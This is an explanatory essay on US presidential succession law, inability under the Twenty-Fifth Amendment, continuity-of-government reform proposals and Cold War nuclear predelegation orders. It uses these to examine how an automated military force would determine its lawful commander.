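# Succession law and continuity-of-government plans as rules for automated forces

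## Who commands when a leader is lost: the rules and the terms

Succession law determines who takes over the powers of a head of state who dies, resigns, falls ill or disappears. In the United States, the Constitution makes the president commander in chief, so losing the president also leaves the armed forces without their top commander. The succession rules have accumulated since 1787 in the Constitution, its amendments and several acts of Congress. They were written for human readers such as vice presidents, cabinet secretaries, members of Congress and military officers.

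An automated force consists of weapons or software in a military chain of command that act on orders without a person deciding each time whether the order is valid. Such a force would have to apply the same succession rules itself. Suppose it receives two contradictory orders, each from a person who claims to be commander in chief. Both carry the right codes, so authentication can't settle which order to follow. That depends on which sender holds the authority, which is determined by the law and by facts about the outside world.

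Senators worried about much the same situation on 30 June 1965, when they debated the Twenty-Fifth Amendment, which deals with presidents who cannot do the job. In the U.S. Senate's *Senate Floor Debates* (1965), Robert Kennedy of New York imagined a cabinet declaring the president disabled while the president dismissed the cabinet, with each side insisting that it had acted first. The country would then have two presidents and two cabinets. Eugene McCarthy of Minnesota raised the delay while Congress found somebody else to judge the president's health, and asked, "who would control the Army, Navy, and Air Force?" Birch Bayh, the amendment's chief sponsor, replied that the president would, and McCarthy asked which one.

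### Two lists

In American law, the line of succession is the legal order in which people take over the president's powers. The Constitution puts the vice president first. If both the president and vice president are gone, the U.S. Code's *Vacancy in offices of both President and Vice President* (2024), cited as 3 U.S.C. 19, sets the rest of the order: the Speaker of the House of Representatives, the president pro tempore of the Senate (a senator who presides when the vice president is away), and then the heads of fifteen executive departments, from the secretary of state down to the secretary of homeland security. USAGov's *Order of presidential succession* lists eighteen places, with the secretary of defense sixth.

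The chain of command is the path by which military orders travel. Under 10 U.S.C. 162 (*Combatant commands*), it runs from the president to the secretary of defense and then to the combatant commanders, the officers who direct American forces in a region or in a field such as space. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, is only an intermediary. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021) describes the chairman as transmitting orders between the secretary and the commanders.

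The difference between the line of succession and the chain of command hardly matters while a vice president is available, because whoever takes over from the president is at the top of both. If the vice president is also lost, the line of succession leads to the Speaker, who until then had no place in the chain of command. The next name in the chain of command is the secretary of defense, who comes after the Speaker, the president pro tempore and the secretaries of state and the treasury in the line of succession. A program that treated section 162 as a list of deputies would wrongly put the secretary of defense in command instead of the Speaker.

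Section 162 sets the route that orders follow but does not provide a replacement when the position at the top is vacant. Section 164 of the U.S. Code makes combatant commanders answerable for missions assigned by the president, or by the secretary with the president's approval, so checking an order from the secretary alone still requires knowing who is president. The route itself applies "unless otherwise directed by the President", so someone claiming the presidency could change it, and software could not tell whether the change was valid until it had determined who was president.

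### Vacancy, inability and the acting president

A vacancy occurs when the president dies, resigns or is removed from office. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Succession* (2020), a vice president first succeeded to the office when William Henry Harrison died on 4 April 1841, one month after his inauguration. Under the Twenty-Fifth Amendment, in force since 1967, a vice president who fills a vacancy becomes president outright.

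When a president dies, command passes instantly to the vice president, along with discretion over how to use it. In July 2026 Donald Trump suggested that he had left the military standing orders to devastate Iran if Tehran had him killed, with a thousand missiles already aimed. Weissert (2026) pointed out in *Trump hints at a ‘dead man’s switch’ if Iran assassinates him* that the United States has no such automatic mechanism. Vice President JD Vance would at once become commander in chief and could carry out the plan, change it or drop it. Garrett Graff, who has written a history of the government's doomsday planning, told Weissert that there was a lot of reason to doubt whether such standing orders would be legal. Applied literally, the succession rule would identify Vance as the source of any new order but would not settle whether the old one still stood, because neither the amendment nor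 section 19 contains a clause on whether a president's orders lapse at death.

The Constitution uses the word "inability", without defining it, for the condition of a living president who cannot discharge the powers and duties of the office. In 2002, for example, George W. Bush had a colonoscopy under anaesthetic and, according to PBS News' *AP Explains* (2020), became the first president to use the Twenty-fifth Amendment to transfer his powers temporarily. Vice President Dick Cheney became acting president, meaning that he exercised the powers of the presidency while Bush kept the office. Software that looked up the current president by title would have taken its orders from Bush instead of Cheney.

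Anyone below the vice president in the line of succession can likewise only act as president. Section 162 mentions "the President" but not an acting president. A programmer would have to specify that the term covers both, which a lawyer assumes without noticing.

### The four parts of a succession rule

A succession rule has four parts: a triggering fact, a certifier (the person or body whose declaration makes the rule take effect), a time limit and a named successor. All four were clear in 2002. The triggering fact was Bush's anaesthetic, and the certifier was Bush himself, who had to declare his inability in writing. Cheney was the successor, and the transfer lasted until Bush declared in writing that he was fit. A problem with any one of the four parts can leave an automated force unable to determine who is in command.

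The triggers in section 19 of the U.S. Code are death, resignation, removal from office, inability and failure to qualify. The list does not mention a president who is missing or captured. Someone has to decide whether a leader who has been out of contact for an hour is dead, unable to serve or just cut off by a communications failure. Bayh told the Senate that a president captured by an enemy could count as unable, but his remark is in the record of the debate, not in the text that a program would read.

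Section 19 names no one to certify that a leader has been lost. This matters little for a resignation or a removal, which leaves a public record, but a great deal for inability. The amendment fills part of the gap by letting either the president, or the vice president together with a majority of the cabinet, declare the president unable. Nobody can make that declaration if the president and the vice president are both unconscious. A law review article, *What to Do If Simultaneous Presidential and Vice Presidential Inability Struck Today*, recommends that the Speaker, the president pro tempore and the cabinet determine inability themselves and then ask Congress to ratify their decision and the procedure they used. People could probably accept that, but an automated force would have to handle an order from a Speaker whose claim rested on a procedure Congress had not yet approved.

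It is unclear exactly when a transfer of power starts and ends. In 1965 Bayh described the president as remaining in charge until the Speaker had received the declaration of inability. *How the Twenty-Fifth Amendment Applies Today* (2026), written by a legal clinic at Yale Law School and published in Just Security, puts the moment at transmission and expressly not at receipt. The two readings might differ by only a few minutes, but two orders could be given in that time. Under section 19, a Speaker who acts as president because of somebody's inability does so only until "the removal of the disability", which has no set date and, again, no one to certify it. The amendment sets firm deadlines for a disputed case, but they run in days. One of them, four days, is simply a compromise between the two that the House wanted and the seven that the Senate wanted.

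The named successor can fail too, most simply by being in the same building as the leader during an attack. On 25 April 2026 a gunman charged a security checkpoint at the Washington hotel where Trump was attending the White House correspondents' dinner. *The presidential line of succession was at the shooting* (Ma, 2026) reports a tally that at least twelve of the eighteen people in the line of succession were also there, including the vice president, the Speaker and the secretaries of state, the treasury and defense. The gunman never reached the ballroom. Had he killed everyone on the tally, applying the succession law literally would still have produced a name, though perhaps one that few officers would have recognised. In the summer of 1881, while James Garfield lay dying, it might have produced none, because both offices that the law then placed after the vice president were vacant, according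 to the Congressional Research Service.

Ma includes Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, among the successors at the dinner, but whether an acting head of department belongs in the line is open to argument. Section 19 covers only officers whom the president appointed with the Senate's consent, and it doesn't specify which post the Senate must have confirmed them for. The Speaker must resign the speakership and his House seat before acting as president, and a program would have to check that he had.

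Bumping is the displacement of an acting president by someone higher in the statutory line who becomes available later. The Congressional Research Service summarises the law as though anyone acting under the statute could be bumped, but the text of the U.S. Code is narrower. A secretary of agriculture who is acting as president must give way to a Speaker who becomes able to act, but not to a secretary of state who recovers from an injury. The person whose orders the force should obey might therefore change within a day, and a programmer who worked from the summary would sometimes have it obey the wrong person.

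### Rules, standards and vehicles in the park

Some conditions in succession law are precise rules. An acting president must be at least thirty-five years old, which a machine can check by subtracting one date from another. It could just as easily look up whether the House has impeached a cabinet secretary. Conditions like these are well suited to formalisation, the translation of legal text into logic or code that a computer can run.

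"Unable to discharge the powers and duties of his office" is a standard, meaning that it states what matters and leaves someone to judge whether a given case meets it. The usual explanation of the difficulty comes from the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), which imagines a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes are doubtful. Hart argued that general words have a core of settled meaning, without which people could not communicate rules at all, and a surrounding penumbra of debatable cases. Deduction cannot settle the debatable cases, so someone must take responsibility for deciding whether the word applies.

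Hart later called this the open texture of legal rules. Their terms have clear cases but no settled answer in borderline cases. The phrase comes from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, who was writing about language in general. Thornton warns in *Closing In on Open Texture* against stretching Hart's legal idea to cover Waismann's concerns.

If Hart was right, an engineer could automate the core of a rule and refer the penumbra to a person. The American legal theorist Lon Fuller thought that even the core could not be applied mechanically. His counterexample was a working military truck that some local patriots want to mount in the park as a war memorial. The truck is as much a vehicle as any car, yet nobody can tell whether the rule forbids it without thinking about what the rule is for. In *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Schauer (2008) describes Fuller as claiming that the language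 of a rule can never determine a legal outcome by itself.

The word "unable" gives Fuller some support, because even unconsciousness, seemingly the clearest case, does not always qualify. Bayh told the Senate that he did not mean a president under anaesthetic at the dentist, but moments later said that he did mean one who was unconscious for thirty minutes while missiles were flying towards the country. A sensor reporting that the president was unconscious would therefore not be enough, because the software would also need to know what else was happening.

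The program might also need to know who is declaring the inability. Gustafson (2009), in *Presidential Inability and Subjective Meaning*, argues that "unable" has two meanings, where earlier scholars had assumed one. When presidents declare their own inability, almost any reason is enough, including a colonoscopy. When the vice president and cabinet declare it, the president must be too impaired to make or communicate a rational decision to step aside. Gustafson's reading seems to fit Bayh's dentist example and Bush's colonoscopy better than a single meaning does. If it is right, a program with one definition of "unable" will misjudge one of the two kinds of case.

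Kalt's *Section Four of the Twenty-fifth Amendment* lists the situations in which a vice president and cabinet are likely to act against a president. The first is a president who cannot communicate. Another is a president who is only "arguably unable" but is about to do something catastrophic and irreversible. This case is harder to judge because both the order and its sender are in doubt. The Yale clinic writing for Just Security counts issuing rational commands to the armed forces among the core duties a president must be able to perform. Software that tried to apply this test directly would have to judge whether an order was rational to determine whether the sender had the authority to give it.

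The senators of 1965 deliberately left inability undefined and instead chose the people who would declare it. Roman Hruska of Nebraska had told his colleagues that the possible situations were infinite and that they could debate for years without providing for them all. Their choice helps a machine considerably, because it only has to check for a signed declaration from the right people, not judge the president's mind. The rule is close to precise unless someone disputes whether the signatories still held office when they signed, as in the quarrel between Kennedy's two cabinets.

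Human forces have put up with all this because people can wait, ask questions and use their judgment. In 1881 the country went seventy-nine days with a president who was mostly unable to govern. An officer with two conflicting orders can telephone someone who knows where the vice president is. To guide officers' judgment, *The Good Officer* (Dehn, 2022) suggests a framework for the constitutional dilemmas that General Mark Milley faced as chairman of the Joint Chiefs, balancing an officer's oath to the Constitution against the general duty to obey the commander in chief. An engineer could program an automated force to wait too, and that would often be the sensible default. But if one of the two claimants really is commander in chief, a force that waits is disobeying a lawful order, and in Bayh's example there were thirty minutes to sort it out.

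## 1787 to 1947: a clause that named no judge and a disputed list of successors

Every American succession rule goes back to one sentence of the Constitution, Article II, Section 1, Clause 6. If a president is removed, dies, resigns or has an "Inability" to exercise the powers and duties that come with the office, then "the Same shall devolve on the Vice President". If neither can serve, Congress may pass a law "declaring what Officer shall then act as President", and that officer serves "until the Disability be removed, or a President shall be elected".

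The sentence does not define inability or assign anyone to decide when it has begun or ended. The phrase "the Same" is also ambiguous. If it means the office, a vice president who steps in becomes president. If it means only the powers and duties, he remains vice president and exercises them for as long as necessary.

These gaps probably resulted more from haste than from design. The delegates added the vice presidency late in the 1787 convention, and the Congressional Research Service notes that neither of the two most important early drafts had a vice president or any rule on succession. *Constitutional Vices* (Amar and Amar, 2002) explains that the delegates were mainly thinking about elections. They wanted electors to vote for two people, one of them from another state, so that national figures would win, and this left a second winner who needed an office.

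### Tyler, Garfield and Wilson

When William Henry Harrison died in April 1841, Vice President John Tyler took the presidential oath and declared that he was now president. Critics replied that he was only exercising a president's powers. The debates of 1787 supported their view, according to the Congressional Research Service, but Congress soon accepted Tyler's claim and referred to him in its documents as President of the United States. Amar and Amar point out that the title also had practical effects. A president earned more than a vice president, and Congress could not tamper with his salary, so he could veto its bills without worrying about his pay.

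The quarrel over whether Tyler held the office or only its powers would not have changed whom an automated force identified as its commander. Harrison was dead, and the clause, applied literally, would have put Tyler in command on either reading. But the clause covers death and inability together, and "the Same" presumably means the same thing for both. If a vice president receives the office itself when a president dies, he also receives it when a president becomes unable to serve, and the clause has no procedure for giving it back.

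This became a practical problem on 2 July 1881, when a gunman shot President James Garfield. Garfield performed only a few minor official acts in the seventy-nine days before he died, yet Vice President Chester Arthur did not take over. John Feerick, a law professor who helped draft the Twenty-Fifth Amendment, writes in the Heritage Foundation's *The Presidential Succession Amendment—Sections 1 and 2* that Tyler's precedent was one of several reasons. Arthur worried that if he stepped in, he would become president permanently and Garfield would have no office to return to.

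The shooting gave Arthur another reason to hold back. The gunman announced that he was a Stalwart, a member of Arthur's faction of the Republican Party, and that Arthur would be president. Police found a letter from him to Arthur with advice on reshuffling the cabinet. Amar and Amar think that a vice president who claimed power in those circumstances might have seemed to be staging a coup. They also ask who should have judged Garfield's condition, which the clause doesn't specify: Garfield, Arthur, the cabinet, Congress or the Supreme Court.

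The clause would have allowed a program either to treat inability as a fact that needed no declaration or to wait for a declaration. Under the first rule, the program would have switched to Arthur soon after the shooting, and perhaps back to Garfield on the day he managed some official business. Waiting for a declaration would have kept Garfield in command for all seventy-nine days.

Woodrow Wilson had a stroke in October 1919, with seventeen months of his term left. He was by most accounts incapacitated for the rest of the term, according to *Preserving Our Institutions* (2009) by the Continuity of Government Commission, a private panel of former officials and scholars. His wife and a close adviser controlled access to him and reported his wishes to everyone else. Vice President Thomas Marshall made clear that he would not challenge Wilson's capacity, and Feerick records that the Tyler precedent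 again caused concern.

An automated force applying the clause literally would have recognized Wilson as president until his term ended, because no one certified his inability. In practice, it would have accepted whatever his wife and adviser reported as his orders. Congress and the states did not remove Arthur's difficulty until 1967, with the Twenty-Fifth Amendment.

### Three acts of Congress

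Congress first used its power to name further successors in 1792. The Senate wanted the president pro tempore and then the Speaker. The House preferred the secretary of state and voted for him by 32 to 22, as the Heritage Foundation's *The Presidential Succession—Congress Clause* recounts from the records of the debate. But the secretary of state was Thomas Jefferson, and his opponents in the Senate did not want him that close to the presidency. The Senate insisted on its own order, and the House gave way by 31 to 24.

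In the 1792 Act, Congress specified exactly how a president's resignation had to be proved, but set no comparable standard for inability. The only acceptable proof of resignation was a signed written statement delivered to the office of the secretary of state. A machine could easily check for such a statement.

Its bigger weakness was that the offices it named were often vacant. Senators chose a president pro tempore only to preside when the vice president was away, and Congress was out of session for months at a time. Both offices were still vacant when Arthur became president after Garfield's death, and he had no vice president either. He had to call Congress into session to elect somebody, and he already had the kidney disease that later killed him. There was again no successor four years later, when Grover Cleveland's vice president died before Congress had chosen its leaders.

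The Act also gave some legislators a personal interest in removing the president. When the Senate tried Andrew Johnson in 1868, the vice presidency was vacant, so a conviction would have made Benjamin Wade, the president pro tempore, acting president. Wade voted to convict, but the Senate fell one vote short.

In 1886 Congress replaced its own leaders in the line of succession with seven cabinet officers, in the order it had created their departments. It wanted successors who would be in office and would normally belong to the president's party.

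Harry Truman objected to this arrangement two months after Franklin Roosevelt's death in 1945. He had no vice president, and there was then no way to appoint one, so his secretary of state was next in line. Truman told Congress that in a democracy a president should not have the power to pick his own successor. He proposed the Speaker instead, whose selection he considered the closest to a choice by the whole people. Ornstein and Marshall, in *Our Perilous Succession Process*, add that he also put the Speaker ahead of the president pro tempore partly because he thought much more highly of Sam Rayburn, the Speaker, than of Kenneth McKellar, the president pro tempore. After Republicans won control of Congress, Truman stood by his plan even though it would now put an opponent next in line. Congress passed most of it in 1947.

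| | 1792 Act | 1886 Act | 1947 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order after the vice president | President pro tempore, Speaker | Seven cabinet officers, starting with the secretary of state | Speaker, president pro tempore, then the cabinet |
| Special presidential election | Yes, unless the vacancy came late in the term | Not required, but an acting president had to summon Congress, which could order one | None |
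| Senate approval of cabinet successors | Not applicable | For the office that puts them in the line | For an office the Act does not specify |
| Bumping | None | None | Congressional leaders can displace cabinet officers |
| Certifier of inability | None | None | None |

### The 1947 Act as a procedure

The 1947 Act, now section 19, applies only when no president or vice president is able to discharge the office. The job then passes down the line to the first person who qualifies and is not disabled. A Speaker or president pro tempore must first resign from that post and from Congress. For a cabinet officer, taking the presidential oath counts as resigning.

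A careless programmer could easily mishandle the resignation requirement. A program that checked whether the acting president was the Speaker would reject every lawful order, because the person giving it would have resigned as Speaker a moment earlier. The program would need to record that the sender was Speaker when the power passed and then resigned.

Legislators must resign because the Constitution bars anyone who holds an office under the United States from sitting in Congress. Cabinet officers must resign only because the Act requires it. The requirement applies even if the president is unconscious for only a day, and some Speakers might well refuse to give up the speakership and their seats in Congress to serve so briefly.

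The line of succession therefore gets shorter each time a successor acts as president. The Continuity of Government Commission describes a scenario in which an airliner hits the Capitol during the president's annual address to Congress. The secretary of agriculture, who has stayed away, acts as president for thirteen hours. A wounded Speaker then displaces him, and three days after the attack the injured president recovers enough to take his powers back. When the president collapses again, neither man is available, since both resigned to serve. Software using a list of successors from the morning of the attack would still treat both men as eligible.

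How long an acting president serves depends on why the president and vice president cannot serve. If both have died, a Speaker or president pro tempore who takes over serves until the end of the presidential term. If one of them is alive but disabled, the acting president serves only until that person recovers. A cabinet officer's service can also end early through "bumping", in which a Speaker or president pro tempore who becomes able to serve takes over.

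### Day 10

Suppose an attack kills the president, the vice president, the Speaker and the president pro tempore. The secretary of state takes the oath and becomes acting president, and the combatant commanders take their orders from her. On day 10 the House elects a new Speaker. He resigns the speakership and his seat, takes the oath at noon, and command passes to him. An order the former secretary signed at eleven was lawful, but one she signs at one o'clock comes from a private citizen, because she gave up her cabinet post when she took the oath.

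The result depends on which house of Congress acts first. If the Senate elects a president pro tempore on day 8, that senator displaces the secretary and serves until the end of the term, because the Act does not let a new Speaker displace a president pro tempore. Truman had asked for such a provision, but Congress left it out. An automated force would need a reliable, dated record of proceedings in both houses, even if the Capitol were in ruins.

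The Act also leaves unclear exactly when the secretary loses command. She may not continue "after a qualified and prior-entitled individual is able to act". Taken literally, these words might remove her as soon as the House elects an eligible Speaker, even if he has not resigned and doesn't want the job, which would leave the country with no acting president. It seems more sensible to treat a Speaker as qualified only once he has resigned, and most commentators assume that he can choose whether to take over. A program would have to adopt one of these readings in advance.

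If the Speaker does have a choice, he can use it to threaten the acting president. *25 Year Later, We Still Haven’t Dealt With the Continuity Gaps* (Ornstein, 2026) describes this as a means of blackmail, in which the acting president must do what the Speaker wants or lose the job. For the rest of the term, the person giving orders to the armed forces might stay in office only as long as somebody outside the chain of command allowed it.

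The new Speaker's election might be open to challenge. The Constitution requires a majority of the House to be present for business, which means 218 members when every seat is filled. Only an election can fill an empty House seat, and special elections take about four months on average. In 2005 the House adopted a rule that permits a smaller, provisional quorum after a calamity. Roll Call's *‘What happens if we do die?’* (2026) quotes Brian Baird, a former congressman who has worked on the problem since 2001, calling the rule "totally unconstitutional". In the Continuity of Government Commission's scenario, only five members are fit to attend, and three of them could form a quorum and elect a Speaker who would be in line for the presidency. The House would record the election as valid, but many lawyers would disagree.

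The day-10 transfer also faces a more basic objection. Under the constitutional clause, the officer whom Congress has designated acts "until the Disability be removed, or a President shall be elected", and neither has happened when the House picks a Speaker. Some scholars therefore conclude that bumping is unconstitutional. If they are right, the secretary of state is still commander in chief at one o'clock, and the man who took the oath at noon has given up his House seat without gaining the presidency's powers. Software that applied the Act would obey him, while software that put the Constitution first and adopted those scholars' reading of it would obey her.

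### Whether a legislator is an "Officer"

A related dispute could change who takes over on the first day. The clause lets Congress choose an "Officer", and in a 1995 article Akhil and Vikram Amar argued that this excludes legislators. They read the word as shorthand for longer phrases elsewhere in the Constitution, such as "Officers of the United States", and argued that the document consistently separates those officers from members of Congress. The lawyer Miller Baker made a similar case to the Senate in 2003, in testimony that the Congressional Research Service quotes. He reasoned that because no one may hold an office under the United States while sitting in Congress, members of Congress are by definition not officers of the United States.

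The Amars also cite James Madison, who sat in the House in 1792 and voted against the succession bill. He wrote to a friend that the bill "certainly errs" and questioned whether the two congressional leaders were officers "in the constitutional sense".

Defenders of the Act rely on the clause's use of "Officer" without "of the United States". Howard Wasserman, a law professor who testified at the same hearing as Baker, suggested that the qualifier may have been left out deliberately, which would make the word broader. The drafting history gives this some support. According to the Heritage Foundation essay, Edmund Randolph's version of 7 September 1787 had "officer of the United States", and the convention's Committee of Style shortened it to "officer" five days later. On the essay's account, the delegates had meanwhile given the longer phrase a narrow meaning in another clause, so the committee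 dropped it to keep Congress's choice wide.

The same essay treats Madison's letter as weaker evidence than the Amars do. He may have been passing on arguments that another congressman, William Giles, had made in the House, and a bill can be flawed without being unconstitutional. The essay also gives weight to the age of the practice. An early Congress put its own leaders in the line of succession, George Washington signed the bill, and it remained law for nearly a century.

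Randolph's missing words seem to be the best evidence on that side, though a committee on style might have cut them just for length. The Continuity of Government Commission thought "Officer" almost certainly meant an executive official. The United States has never lost its president and vice president at the same time, so no Speaker has had to defend a claim to act as president. If it did, better data about who was alive would not settle whether the successor was the Speaker, under a literal application of the Act, or the secretary of state, under the Amars' argument.

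### Acting secretaries

The 1886 Act covered only officers whom the Senate had approved "to the offices therein named", so a deputy running a department did not qualify. Congress left those words out in 1947, which created the present doubt about acting secretaries. The Continuity of Government Commission concludes that the 1947 Act, read literally, includes an acting secretary whom the Senate once confirmed to another post, such as the department's second in command. Several acting secretaries told the Commission that officials had placed them in the line of succession. The contrary argument is that the Act lists the "Secretary of State", and a deputy running the department does not hold that office.

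The point would matter most after an attack. Each department has its own order of succession, so if the secretary of state dies, an undersecretary may take charge within minutes. That undersecretary could claim to rank ahead of a surviving secretary of the treasury, and both could show a genuine record of Senate confirmation.

Inauguration day carries a similar risk. Most of the outgoing cabinet resigns shortly beforehand, and the Senate does not start confirming the new one until hours or days afterwards. If the president, the vice president and both congressional leaders died at the ceremony, the only remaining candidates might be acting secretaries from the previous administration.

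### Proposals for repair

The American Enterprise Institute and the Brookings Institution, two Washington research organisations, set up the Continuity of Government Commission in 2002. In its 2009 report on the presidency, the commission recommended removing congressional leaders from the line or, if Congress would not accept that, at least abolishing bumping. It also recommended excluding acting secretaries. These changes would do the most to make the rule one a machine could apply, because they would remove the disputes over day 10, "Officer" and deputies.

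Other recommendations dealt with the danger of losing everyone in the line of succession at once. After the vice president, the line would run through the secretaries of state and defense, the attorney general and the secretary of the treasury. Four or five new officers living outside Washington, perhaps former presidents or secretaries of state, would come next and would receive regular security briefings. If the president and vice president were both lost in the first two years of a term, voters would choose a new president within five months. The Commission also suggested that the Senate confirm some of an incoming president's cabinet before the inauguration.

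The Commission asked Congress to write an inability procedure for successors below the vice president, and to name a substitute body, such as the state governors, in case an attack destroyed the cabinet. This would have established who certifies inability in some of the cases where the succession acts name no one.

The American Enterprise Institute revived the commission in 2021, and the new panel reported on the presidency in December 2022. It dropped the officers outside Washington and proposed a line of cabinet members only. Jean Bordewich, who served on the panel, wrote in the Washington Monthly that it also wanted to end bumping and exclude acting secretaries. If both the president and vice president were incapacitated, the next cabinet member in line could start the process of declaring an inability.

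Congress has enacted neither set of proposals. Bordewich (2026) reports in *Keep the Government Running* that Congress paid "scant attention" to the second commission and that a recent attempt to create a joint committee on the continuity of Congress stalled. The reforms under discussion in 2026 are still largely those the two commissions proposed.

The shooting at the correspondents' dinner in April 2026 briefly revived the argument. Ornstein and Marshall point out that Charles Grassley, the ninety-two-year-old president pro tempore, was not in the room. If the other successors had died there, Grassley would have acted as president for more than thirty-three months, and a new Speaker could not have displaced him. They believe Congress has no will to act, and as a fallback they propose putting the House leader of the president's own party next in line after the vice president. That would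 keep the presidency with the party that won it. But when the president's party is in the minority, its House leader presides over nothing and would probably not be an "Officer" on either side's reading of the clause.

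## 1957 to 1985: standing nuclear orders for a dead or missing leader

In June 1956 Dwight Eisenhower was unconscious for six hours during and after an operation for ileitis, an inflammation of the bowel. No one declared him unable to serve. According to Time magazine, his staff improvised. Cabinet members stayed by their telephones, the air strike forces went on special alert, and a stand-in, presumably Vice President Richard Nixon, would have ordered retaliation if an enemy had attacked. Time called the procedure workable but "probably extralegal".

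A surprise nuclear attack might have left no staff to improvise a response. Eisenhower and his successors prepared for that through predelegation, in which a president gives commanders permission in advance to act if he is dead or they cannot reach him. The forces can then act before anyone has worked out who the next president is under succession law.

### Eisenhower's instructions

In April 1956 Eisenhower authorised the use of nuclear weapons against aircraft attacking the United States. A second authorisation, on 22 May 1957, also allowed their use against attacks from the sea and attacks on American forces abroad, and in retaliation for a nuclear attack on the country itself. It took effect only in late 1959, after the Defense Department had written detailed instructions that the State Department and Eisenhower accepted.

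Much of the work went into the wording. In *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, James Lay, the executive secretary of the National Security Council, examined an August 1958 draft that defined an attack as "a major hostile assault" posing an immediate and vital threat to the country or to major American forces. But one of the draft's examples was a single submarine trying to slip into a large American port. The draft also let commanders assume that an unidentified submarine or aircraft taking part in an attack was Soviet or Chinese, and Lay asked whether it might belong to a Middle Eastern country. The draft counted firing at attacking forces inside Soviet territory as defence, although with long-range weapons it might amount to retaliation. Hart would have recognised these as penumbral cases, and they arose in an order meant for a handful of senior officers.

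Eisenhower also worried about delegation, and told a meeting in June 1958 that delegating authority to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out" (Burr, 2001, *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*). He wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions, and each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. In November 1959, after more than two years of drafting, he asked Thomas Gates, the deputy secretary of defense, to meet the commanders and make sure they agreed on the "letter and spirit" of the text, so he was still relying partly on their sense of what he meant.

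The instructions ruled out a nuclear reply to minor incidents but mostly did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks on forces overseas. Burr points out that if Soviet-bloc armies had overwhelmed American troops in West Germany with conventional weapons, the American commander in Europe could have responded with nuclear ones.

The commander of Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers, received his own version, which the State Department has published as *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*. He could act only when there was clearly no time for a specific decision by the president or an "other person empowered to act in his stead". He had to ensure that nobody assumed the authority "through accident or misinformation". The authority lapsed as soon as he could communicate with either of them.

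These limits raise the question of succession, because the commander could not know whether his permission had ended without knowing who was empowered to act for the president. The declassified text does not identify that person. If a caller had claimed to be the Speaker and acting president, the commander would have faced the same legal questions about the claim as anyone else.

The Atlantic commander's version, the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, includes a test for whether an attack had happened. He had to identify every possible means of communication in advance and try them all. He could assume that the United States had been attacked only after establishing that communications were impossible. He was therefore to treat silence as evidence both that he could not consult his superiors and that there was a war. A technical failure that disabled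 every channel would have met both conditions, unless passages that are still classified required a further check. He also had to warn the crews of his retaliatory forces that he might recall them before they reached their targets. This meant he could correct a mistake while bombers were in the air, though not after a missile had been launched.

### Kennedy and Johnson renew the orders

On 19 January 1961, the day before his inauguration, John F. Kennedy received a briefing on emergency procedures from Eisenhower and his staff secretary, Andrew Goodpaster. The National Security Archive's *Bill Clinton-Boris Yeltsin Discussions of the Nuclear Football* (2018) describes a book of the advance authorisations that they showed him, among other items. They also told him about Eisenhower's private arrangement for Nixon to take over if the president was temporarily incapacitated. An aide with emergency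 papers had routinely accompanied Nixon. Kennedy kept the authorisations in force but provided no such aide for his own vice president, Lyndon Johnson, who first heard about the papers on the day Kennedy died.

Johnson approved an updated version in March 1964. That September his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, summarised it for him in the White House's one-page *Summary of the existing plans for emergency use of nuclear weapons* (1964), which covered four emergencies.

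| Emergency | Duty to contact the president | Permitted response |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the United States through air or space | None if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Imminent missile attack from the sea | None if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Retaliation for a nuclear attack on the United States | Every effort | Strategic attack on the Soviet Union |
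| Major assault on major American forces at sea or abroad | Every effort consistent with preserving the command | The hostile forces, but not the Soviet Union itself |

In the two defensive cases, it was enough that reaching the president would take too long, even if he was neither dead nor missing. Bundy attributed this latitude to Eisenhower's belief that using nuclear weapons was "a very much less serious matter" when they would hit only military forces.

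The rule in the last row was meant to limit escalation. William Burr of the National Security Archive argues that presidents saw a clash over somewhere like Berlin as one of the most likely causes of war, and did not want a commander in Europe to escalate it into an attack on the Soviet homeland. On this reading, predelegation was partly a way of avoiding all-out war. Burr also sees problems with this approach, because the first American nuclear war plan called for massive strikes at the outset and no one knew whether the Soviet Union would cooperate in keeping a nuclear war in Europe limited.

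### The Speaker drops out

On 4 March 1964, three weeks before he approved the update, Johnson met with the Joint Chiefs of Staff and heard who would hold the authority if he could not. According to handwritten notes by his military aide, General Chester Clifton, the vice president would be in charge if commanders were "unable to get President". If there was no vice president, "then the power is in McNamara's hands", referring to Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense.

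The vice presidency had been vacant since Johnson succeeded Kennedy, so the next person in line under the 1947 Act was the Speaker, John McCormack, who does not appear in the notes. Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, calls the arrangement "not strictly by the book". He thinks Johnson and his advisers had in mind the National Command Authority, meaning the president and the secretary of defense as the two officials who control the forces. They seem to have treated the chain of command as a list of deputies.

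One possible defence of the notes is that Johnson was delegating authority over nuclear weapons to McNamara and leaving the presidency to the Speaker. *Authority to order the use of nuclear weapons*, a 1975 study for Congress, concludes that the president alone has the basic authority but may delegate it to subordinate officers. This reading would be easier to reconcile with the law, but it would still leave two people able to give orders. McNamara could have ordered a strike as Johnson's delegate while McCormack, having resigned his seat and taken the oath, ordered the forces to hold back. Applied literally, the 1947 Act would have identified McCormack as the person to obey, while the notes would have identified McNamara.

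Eisenhower's instructions handled this better. According to a National Security Archive summary (2001), the secretary of defense or the top commanders could order retaliation only if they could not reach the president or his successors. Clifton's notes don't mention the successors. But they are only jottings, and most of the text that Johnson approved three weeks later remains secret, so that text may have included the Speaker.

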